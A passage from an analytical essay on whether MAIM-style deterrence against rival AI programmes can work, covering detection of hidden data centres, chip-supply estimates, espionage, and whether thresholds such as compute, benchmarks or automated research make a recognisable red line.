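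Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The analysts concluded that the first building was running in June 2025 because coloured smears on the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning. In March 2026, a crane over another building suggested that it wasn't finished, but by May cars were parked in front of it and its fans were turning too. A local government notice about a "completion acceptance filing" helped them date a third. By August 2026, they put the site at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2.

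That is a lot to learn from seven high-resolution images, and intelligence agencies with their own satellites can presumably do better. But the margins of error are wide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that a site's true cooling capacity can be double Epoch's estimate or half of it. In September 2026 Epoch thought its database of 86 sites covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. Only three of those sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to what open sources can verify rather than to where the computers are.

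### How large could a hidden site be?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data centre must be to escape recognition. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on such a small building. They cite an automated classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but none of the smaller ones. At a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

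Those figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They also estimate a rough upper limit from the number of chips unaccounted for. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and much of the rest is probably traceable too. That leaves something like a million chips, so a hidden cluster couldn't be much bigger than that. In practice it would surely be far smaller, because the missing chips must be scattered among many owners. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

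A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about an eleventh of the capacity of Colossus 2. It would be larger than Horinger and about as large as the biggest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list for September 2024. So a secret project of this size would be well behind the leaders in computing power, but it could probably train a model at least as good as the best of two years ago.

Powering a hidden data center would be awkward but possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate enough in secret. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even a site of this size on the seabed is technically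 feasible. But large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance that a seabed site would make sense only to a government that cared more about concealment than cost, and a disused mine would be much easier.

None of this is evidence that anyone has built such a place. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a vast military complex could hold a covert AGI programme. It reports no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would conceal any such evidence. It would, but the same reasoning applies to any large building in China, so the lack of evidence is no reason to suspect this complex in particular. American analysts misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes partly because they took gaps in the evidence as signs of concealment.

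### Electricity and chips

Data centres use electricity at a steady rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, so a power company's records could in principle reveal a data centre. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories show the same steady use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American count of 137 mining sites, with individual sites as large as 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also have to steal the records, and a site with its own generators wouldn't appear in them.

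Chip supply is a better guide, because only a few companies make the essential parts and equipment. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Analysts can therefore estimate national totals from customs and production data. Epoch AI, for example, used memory supply to estimate the most that Huawei could produce. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. That makes a sudden, secret Chinese lead in domestically made chips very unlikely over the next couple of years.

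Smuggled chips are harder to count. In 2025 Bloomberg reported, from investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in the country's western deserts. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, people familiar with American investigations into chip exports hadn't known of plans on that scale and doubted that any network could smuggle so many. American officials thought that about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China. They may have been right, since a company can ask for chips that it never gets. Even so, journalists had found the plans in documents that the people close to the investigations apparently hadn't read.

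Chinese documents can reveal a lot about the country's AI data centres. *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, counts 856 organisations involved in building them. At least 88 have documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. The report also cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. That count doesn't show how many are operating, and TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* describes inland sites that stand idle.

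Supply estimates could also be wrong if China found a source of chips that outsiders didn't know about. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* summarises a Reuters investigation into a secure laboratory in Shenzhen where, in early 2025, former ASML engineers finished a prototype of a machine for making the most advanced chips. The prototype takes up nearly a whole factory floor, but it is indoors, so satellites were unlikely to find it.

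### What the computers are doing

A government that knew where every chip in a rival's country was still wouldn't know who was using them or for what. Epoch AI says the sites it tracks may be used to "experiment on, train, and deploy" models. Even in the United States, where public records are plentiful, Epoch's *Google Omaha* marks Google DeepMind's use of that site as "speculative". Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch lists Anthropic as its user.

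Satellites can detect a data centre's heat, but they cannot use it to tell whether the chips inside are training a model, serving customers or doing automated research. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. When a company serves customers, its chips handle many separate requests. Automated research would look like a mixture of the two, with large numbers of AI systems reading, writing code and running experiments. Someone measuring power and network traffic inside the building might be able to tell these uses apart, but they would need the owner's co-operation.

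This is a serious difficulty for MAIM, because the danger sign it relies on is an intelligence recursion. A company could start one without any new buildings or chips, in a data centre that had been serving customers the day before. A better algorithm is no easier to see, since it may be a few pages of mathematics, and it can make every chip in the country more useful.

Published research also reveals some of what a state's laboratories are doing. In testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan described several methods that Chinese laboratories have published, including a DeepSeek technique that reduces the memory and computing a model needs and that other Chinese laboratories have since adopted. Many Chinese companies also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A rival can test these models thoroughly and learn more about their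 abilities than photographs would reveal. But each company decides what to release and when, so outsiders may not know that its best system exists.

### Spies and hackers

An employee can tell a foreign government things a photograph can't show, such as whether researchers have begun to hand their work over to AI. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and Soviet spies got the bomb's design out even though the FBI checked employees' backgrounds. Far fewer people need to know an AI laboratory's most important secrets, so it is harder for a foreign government to recruit one of them.

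Secrets also leak without spies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes in detail the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems. The article checks his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data, because even a genuine leak can contain boasts and mistakes. Human sources also lie, as when an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented the mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States described to the UN in 2003.

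*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but fill it with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. But AI may also help counterintelligence services predict where a foreign officer will meet an agent.

Hacking can reveal more than any other method, including internal messages, code, experiment logs and perhaps model weights. American companies seem to be vulnerable to it. In April 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, described American laboratories as "unable, for cultural and economic reasons" to adopt the security they needed. Gladstone told TIME that even the most advanced data centres then under construction were probably open to theft and sabotage (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Gladstone was arguing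 for a new, secure data centre project, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of existing ones, but many people who don't want such a project also think the laboratories' security is poor.

Secret sources are hard to use in support of a threat, because the target must believe that the other side would notice a breach. A government can't prove that it has a spy in a laboratory without endangering the spy, and if it reveals that it has access to the laboratory's network, it will probably lose that access almost immediately. Satellite images are much easier to show to a rival, but they are the weakest evidence of what the rival is doing.

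### Arnold's objections to MAIM

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM requires more of intelligence agencies than they can deliver. His essay appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Dan Hendrycks edits. Arnold raises four challenges: the usual indicators are weak proxies for progress, progress may be too fast to follow, development will be spread over many places, and spying can itself provoke the other side.

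The MAIM proposal mostly calls for states to watch computing power, chips and data centres. Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. His main example is R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. It reasoned through problems step by step before answering, and it came close to the best model OpenAI then offered to the public. According to Arnold, R1 cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. DeepSeek's developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms.

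It isn't clear what American intelligence agencies knew about R1 beforehand. Arnold says only that it "possibly" shocked them. He quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, which reported that senior policymakers under both Biden and Trump "professed to have been surprised". The Cipher Brief inferred from this that the agencies hadn't gone beyond initial research to give a warning. That is plausible, but policymakers' surprise is weak evidence of what analysts knew, because busy officials can miss warnings and may later prefer to say they received none.

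Much of the warning about DeepSeek's R1 was public. The company had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024, and in December it published a detailed paper on V3, the model on which it built R1. Anyone who followed Chinese AI closely could have seen that the company was capable. More satellites wouldn't have helped those who were surprised, because they had mostly failed to see what the published evidence meant.

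Even after DeepSeek released its models, outsiders couldn't agree on how much hardware it had used. The V3 paper describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, DeepSeek trained R1 on a cluster of 50,000. The figures may count different things, since a company can own many more chips than it uses for one run. Analysts could at least download DeepSeek's weights. They would be in a far worse position if they had to judge a secret model from an estimate of its chips.

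Chip counts are still useful, but they are a better guide to how widely a country can use AI than to how good its best model is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States had far more computing power. But it expected the American lead in chips to matter a great deal for the economy.

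Arnold's worry about speed is harder to assess. Even the fastest of the largest sites take a year or more to go from empty land to operation, which gives other states plenty of warning, but an algorithmic breakthrough might give them none. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI passes far beyond human ability within minutes, hours or days. No espionage service could discover this, convince its government and get a decision in time. If the same process took a year, a well-placed source would have a reasonable chance of giving warning in time. Nobody has run a full intelligence recursion, so estimates of its length are guesses, though some are better informed than others.

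The third challenge is dispersal. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites, and doubts that either country's intelligence services can watch all of its rival's laboratories. A single training run may also become easier to spread across distant sites. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes an improved DeepMind method in which groups of chips work separately and share only parts of the model at a time, in compressed form, while training continues. This makes slower links between sites more practical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists the growing success of such methods among the problems for verifying an agreement.

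A government that dispersed 100,000 H100-equivalents across sites of 1,000 each would need a hundred sites. Each would be inconspicuous, but each would also need staff, deliveries and a fast connection, so foreign spies would have many more people to bribe and networks to tap. I would expect a government to hide one or two medium-sized sites before it tried this.

Finally, spying can make things worse. A laboratory that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to check on its progress, copy its model or prepare sabotage. The doubt is reasonable, because CNAS wants Washington to prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first, and espionage is the first step on MAIM's escalation ladder. Arnold notes that the Cold War superpowers tolerated much of each other's spying. But a summit in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in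 May 1960. Arnold also expects states to spread disinformation that understates their progress, which would be a sensible precaution for any government that feared sabotage.

### Which side sees more?

China can probably observe American AI development more easily than the United States can observe China's. American permits, company accounts and news reports are open to everyone, and Arnold calls security at American laboratories "shockingly lax", though he sees some signs of improvement. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate because the leading firms have close ties to the government and must assist it on request, and because the state can watch its own people with few legal limits.

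The main American advantage in observing Chinese AI is that Chinese companies publish so much. That advantage will last only as long as they keep publishing, and some Americans already assume that the published models aren't the best ones. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that proposed an AGI Manhattan Project, said in May 2025 that China was doing better than Americans thought and that he assumed "their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). He thought Americans should always assume so. That may be a prudent rule for a competitor, but it would be dangerous for someone deciding whether to bomb a data centre, because no published model, however good, could reassure them that China wasn't hiding a better one.

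The imbalance in intelligence somewhat favours MAIM. The United States has much more computing power, so the project most likely to need restraining is American, and China knows more about American AI development than the United States knows about China's. American proposals to stop a Chinese project would rely on weaker intelligence about a country that is better at keeping secrets.

### The reply from MAIM's supporters

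Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply directly to Arnold in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They say that security at most laboratories is so poor that a well-resourced state can get at their information, and that a company could fix this only slowly and with serious harm to its competitiveness. They also say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

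The claim that states can detect each other's AI projects is largely right about hardware. A site like New Carlisle uses about a hundred times as much power as the smallest site that satellites reliably find, and anyone who tried to hide a project of that size would almost certainly fail. The claim is weaker for a project a tenth as large, which could fit in a mine. Detecting a data centre also doesn't show what it is for. Every leading company already has huge ones, and a rival can't tell from their existence whether they serve a bid for dominance or a popular chatbot.

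So the argument depends on penetrating the laboratories. The evidence from 2025 that this can be done to American ones is fairly good. Arnold, Gladstone AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja disagree about much else, but they all describe security there as poor. Companies may have tightened it since, and a company that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to. There is much less public evidence about Chinese laboratories, and Arnold's view that they are harder to get into seems right. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves list the surveillance of rival AI projects as a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one that technical fixes alone won't solve.

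Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, not a special fault of MAIM. This has some force as a defence of MAIM against its alternatives, since states would be frightened and badly informed with or without it. But it doesn't make the threat more credible, because a government that can't tell whether its rival has started a recursion can't reliably punish it for starting one.

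### How well prepared are American agencies?

In his CNAS report, Stokes recommends that the United States develop a "technically sophisticated way" to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, so he evidently thinks its monitoring needs to improve. But if AGI arrives as gradually as he thinks it may, even a good tracking system might never show clearly whether a state has reached it.

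ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses American computing power unless it requires the companies that rent it out to identify their customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its methods but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and keeps it private.

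These judgements, like The Cipher Brief's about DeepSeek, come from people without access to classified work. Intelligence failures are more likely to become public than successes, so the agencies may be better than they look. ChinaTalk's article estimating Chinese computing power expresses hope that the government secretly has a credible estimate of its own.

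## Is there a recognisable point at which AI research becomes dangerous?

A government that threatens to attack a rival's AI programme has to decide what would trigger the attack. For a nuclear programme, it can choose among several triggers that both sides can describe in numbers. One of the main disputes about MAIM is whether AI research has any such trigger.

### Kilograms and percentages

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and enrichment means removing most of the others. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with a thousand atoms must remove about 845 of them to reach 4.5 per cent uranium-235. That is the level of the fuel in Iran's Bushehr power station, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). By 60 per cent, the plant has removed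 988. A stock of 60 per cent uranium is so alarming because the plant needs to remove only about four more of the original thousand atoms to reach the 90 per cent that weapons need.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines highly enriched uranium as uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. It also defines a "significant quantity" of each material as roughly the amount at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent contain at most 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits the agency's estimate of up to ten bombs.

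These figures are partly conventions. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the agency uses them to plan inspections, and that they aren't the minimum needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Energy Department uses a figure of 4 kilograms. If the IAEA also adopted the 4-kilogram figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can't easily afford. But nobody disputes that a bomb needs kilograms of a few rare materials, and inspectors who are let in can weigh them.

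Breakout time is how long a state would take to get a bomb once it decided to, though estimates depend heavily on what counts as getting one. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said Iran was probably one or two weeks from producing enough weapons-grade material for a bomb. *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, gives an American estimate of nine to twelve months, but that estimate includes building a usable device and was made after the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants.

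The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components if it had everything else ready. Highly enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. The agency uses these conversion times to work out how often inspectors must visit to catch a theft before the material can be made into a bomb.

A nuclear test is the hardest marker to miss. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples in the days and weeks after the first Soviet test in 1949. Until then, estimates of when the Soviets would build a bomb had varied wildly. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected them to need twenty years, and that Truman thought they would "never"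 manage it. Even after the samples were collected, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence. But a state that wants to prevent a rival's first bomb has to act before a test, on less certain signs.

### Countries that stop short, and estimates that miss

A country can also pass one of these markers and then stop. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, called it peaceful, and did not decide to build an arsenal until 1989, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German intelligence. In 1969 British analysts had told ministers to expect at least six months' warning of an Indian test, but that warning never came. The analysts had admitted that India could prepare a mere demonstration quickly and in secret.

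Iran spent years building up highly enriched uranium without, as far as American intelligence could tell, deciding to make a bomb. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, calls this a policy of "nuclear threshold status" and suggests that the war has shown the policy was foolish. Iran's attackers didn't wait for it to decide. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that even a country's leaders might not know whether it wants nuclear weapons, or how soon.

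The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American estimates of sixteen countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the work, found that the United States had overestimated these programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, counts nine overestimates. Montgomery told him that many of the errors arose because existing policy distorted the analysis. American warnings about North Korea, for instance, became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened.

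North Korea is an awkward example, however. When Koch's article appeared in 2010, Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea had an enrichment programme. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant and told him it had 2,000 centrifuges. This doesn't prove that the earlier estimates were right, but scholars who correct intelligence agencies can also be wrong.

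Other scholars think the agencies have done much better. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of foreign nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966, and finds that nearly 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were very inaccurate in the late 1950s and very accurate a few years later, and Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. Good Authority's contributor puts British and American accuracy at well over 90 per cent.

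These results conflict less than they seem to. Most countries never seek a bomb, so an analyst who predicts that they won't will usually be right. Montgomery and Mount looked only at countries under suspicion, which are the only ones anybody would consider bombing. Miller's finding about learning is less encouraging for AI. American analysts improved by watching many countries over many years, but nobody has yet seen a country reach superintelligence.

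Analysts often know more about a bomb programme's materials than about the intention behind it, whereas AI is closer to the reverse. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most of the leading companies openly plan to have AI systems do AI research, and OpenAI has given March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher. It is harder for a rival to establish how far any of these companies has got.

### Computing power

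A trigger for an attack ought to mean the same thing to both sides. The developer must be able to measure it to know when to stop, and the rival must be able to see it. It should also be closely connected to the danger.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is easy to define and easy for the developer to measure. Some laws already use it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

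A rival would find a limit at that level very hard to enforce. Colossus 2 could do 10²⁵ operations in about six hours if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, whose cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's from above, could do them in under ten months. A limit a hundred times higher would be easier to police, but a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in the same time.

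The number of operations is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms achieve more with fewer operations, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, adds that a model can improve considerably after its main training run. Its developers can train it further on particular skills, or give it software for using tools and working through long tasks, and they can't fully foresee how much this will help. Regulators can accept such a crude measure because a company that crosses the threshold only has to do more paperwork and testing, but it would be weak grounds for starting a war.

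### Test scores

Benchmarks are standard tests of what a model can do. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought definitions of AGI based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk.

A dispute in September 2026 shows one reason. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. On 3 September, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and passes back its answers. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

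OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. *AGI has arrived*, an article in the Spanish newspaper Expansión, reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of the AI companies, disputed that it was. If China had threatened to act when an American model reached AGI, defined as scoring 90 per cent on this test, the two governments could have disagreed in good faith about whether that had happened.

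The speed of AI progress also makes it hard to predict when research will become dangerous. A country can enrich uranium only as fast as its centrifuges allow, so inspectors can estimate when it will have enough for a bomb. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to well over half in about six months, and nobody could have predicted the timing of that rise from a production rate. MIRI notes that even developers haven't been able to predict how good their next model will be at a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities.

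A rival can't test a model that the developer keeps to itself, and a developer that feared sabotage could stop publishing scores. Companies may also have reasons to exaggerate. In the RAND exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, players first heard that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. They then learned that an American company seeking government support had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

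### Long tasks and automated research

The Federation of American Scientists' participants preferred to ask what a system could do in practice, such as work alone for long periods or take over a large part of research and development. Both abilities are closer to the dangers MAIM is meant to prevent.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the first with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. By May, METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

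If a government had drawn its red line at models that can independently do a month of human work, neither it nor the developer could have used METR's tests to tell how close a model was. METR can add longer tasks, but someone has to find out how long each one takes a person, which is slow and expensive for month-long tasks. There is also no obvious reason to choose a month over a week or a year. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown fairly smoothly, and that trend doesn't show when useful software becomes a threat to another country.

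Measures of automated research are even less settled. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, so the figures are in effect self-assessments.

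The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim also rested on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that the agents completed successfully.

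An analyst in Beijing can't tell from these announcements which company is further ahead, because Anthropic reports a share of work, OpenAI reports a milestone, and the two can't be converted into each other. These disclosures are unusually detailed, and a secret project would make none.

MIRI's essay calls the underlying difficulty "salami slicing". A state can move towards a forbidden goal in steps so small that no single one justifies a response. AI laboratories do this without intending to, since each model helps its makers a bit more than the last.

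### Intelligence recursion as the line

Hendrycks and Khoja's red line is the intelligence recursion, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describes the trigger as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

Fully automated AI research is a better marker of danger than a benchmark score, because it describes an activity and the reason that activity is dangerous. A developer would presumably know if it had handed its research over to thousands of machines. But it is hard to say when research counts as "fully" automated.

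Suppose AI systems do part of the research instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace. If the AI's share is 26 per cent, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. At 50 per cent it goes twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times, and at 95 per cent twenty times. Real gains would be smaller, because AI systems need time and chips to run experiments. Anthropic's 26 per cent also isn't a measure of hours saved.

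The calculation partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because it puts most of the acceleration near the end, so the last stretch before full automation would differ from what came before. But it also means that research could go ten times as fast while people still did a tenth of the work. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats a tenfold speed-up as alarming enough to justify action, and a company could reach it without starting a fully autonomous project. The company could also keep a few people on to approve experiments and truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous.

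MIRI objects that a recursion is about the last possible moment to react. It uses the nuclear term "breakout" and calls the distance extremely short, because the same systems that write ordinary software could start improving AI, and their successors might soon produce something like a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. The IAEA can plan inspections because it knows roughly how long it takes to turn enriched uranium into a bomb. Nobody has a tested figure for how long it would take to get from a recursion to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, but MIRI thinks it could plausibly outpace any response.

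A rival would also have to detect that point. According to the Modern War Institute essay, neither side is likely to have intelligence good enough to tell when superintelligence has arrived or when "a recursive improvement loop has properly materialized", and there will probably be no equivalent of the paper filters that detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Those filters worked because a nuclear explosion releases particles into air that anyone can sample. A recursive improvement loop would release nothing similar, so the evidence would mostly come from spies and hackers.

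*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that threats of sabotage would help here, because a threatened state might agree to inspections. MIRI considers this circular. To gain access through a threat, a state must first threaten to respond to something it can already see, but it wants access because it can't see a recursion. It could instead threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but then it would be threatening to attack on suspicion alone. MIRI's objection seems right, but states sometimes agree to inspections for other reasons, such as to reassure a nervous rival.

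MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres, because both are far easier to observe. It admits that this would delay some of AI's benefits, which matters more to most governments than to an institute whose co-founder wants training runs halted worldwide.

The United States and China have also both crossed this line. China would have to threaten war over buildings that mostly serve paying customers, and Americans would find that threat hard to believe. The visible signs of AI development appear long before the danger does, which makes a threat based on them harder to believe. A threat to act at the last moment before superintelligence is easier to believe, but only if the rival can recognise that moment.

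MIRI also thinks it would be hard to forbid the dangerous research while allowing the profitable kind. Companies want models that are excellent at programming, and such models are likely to be good at AI research as well. A line drawn at the ability to automate research would therefore stop a great deal of commercial development, which MAIM is meant to leave alone.

### Would crossing the line decide anything?

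A red line matters only if crossing it has bad consequences. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique of MAIM, argues that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". Even if states could measure AI progress accurately, they might not find such a threshold, because there may be no single advance that suddenly puts one state at another's mercy.

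The Modern War Institute essay contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, whose power was obvious as soon as the United States used it. AI may be more like electricity, which took decades to transform economies because people had to reorganise factories and invent devices that used it. People may also take a long time to agree that AGI or superintelligence has arrived, particularly if it doesn't resemble human intelligence. The essay also allows that AI could be a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner an immediate advantage.

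In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney gave three reasons why the leader's advantage might stay small. China was then only about six months behind the United States, and progress was gradual enough for it to keep up. China could also steal the weights of a model it couldn't match. Even a state behind in AI could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to keep a believable threat of retaliation.

A defender of MAIM answered that the danger lies in the gap between two countries, which a recursion could widen very quickly. For example, if the leader's research goes ten times as fast as before, a rival six months behind will soon be five years behind, measured at the old pace. On this view, stealing the leader's weights is also a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

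This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the red line harder to draw. If the gap is what matters, the same American model might justify an attack only in years when Chinese laboratories were struggling. American developers would have to know how good China's best unpublished models were to tell whether they were safe from attack. No nuclear marker depends in this way on the threatening state's own progress.

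### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They say American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows what counts as sufficiently destructive, but nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws constrain people with words like "reasonable", and they consider tax law, which avoids such words, particularly fragile. They accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example.

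A vague threshold can help deterrence. A state that doesn't know exactly what AI research would trigger a strike may stop well short of it, but if the threshold were precise, the state would be tempted to go right up to it. The United States has long been deliberately unclear about whether it would fight for Taiwan, and China has not invaded.

But attacking a power grid and invading an island are unmistakable acts, and the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. With AI, both sides may be unsure whether the forbidden act has happened. China also gives up very little in peacetime by staying well back from an attack on the American grid, whereas an AI company that stayed well back from automated research would give up the work on which it is competing hardest.

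The record on cyberattacks is also less reassuring than it looks. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of American energy, water and transport organisations, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future conflict. If so, the vague threat may have prevented the final step, an attack, but not the long series of preparations for it. That would be of little help with a technology for which most of the danger lies in the preparations.

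The comparison with "reasonable" leaves out the courts, which decide what the word means case by case and publish their judgments. The United States and China have no court to interpret MAIM, so they might first learn where the line is from an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on continual talks between the two governments to clarify the line. That could work, and the channel Trump and Xi agreed to set up would be one place to start.

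If talking fails, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. An open cyberattack might do that, but covert sabotage wouldn't, because it works best when the victims blame their own engineers. Even a laboratory that discovered the sabotage would have to guess which of its projects had provoked it, unless the attacker told it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack. That may be true if the aim is to stop a project, but a state can't obey a warning if it doesn't know who sent it or what it was about.

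## Would a strike stop the programme?

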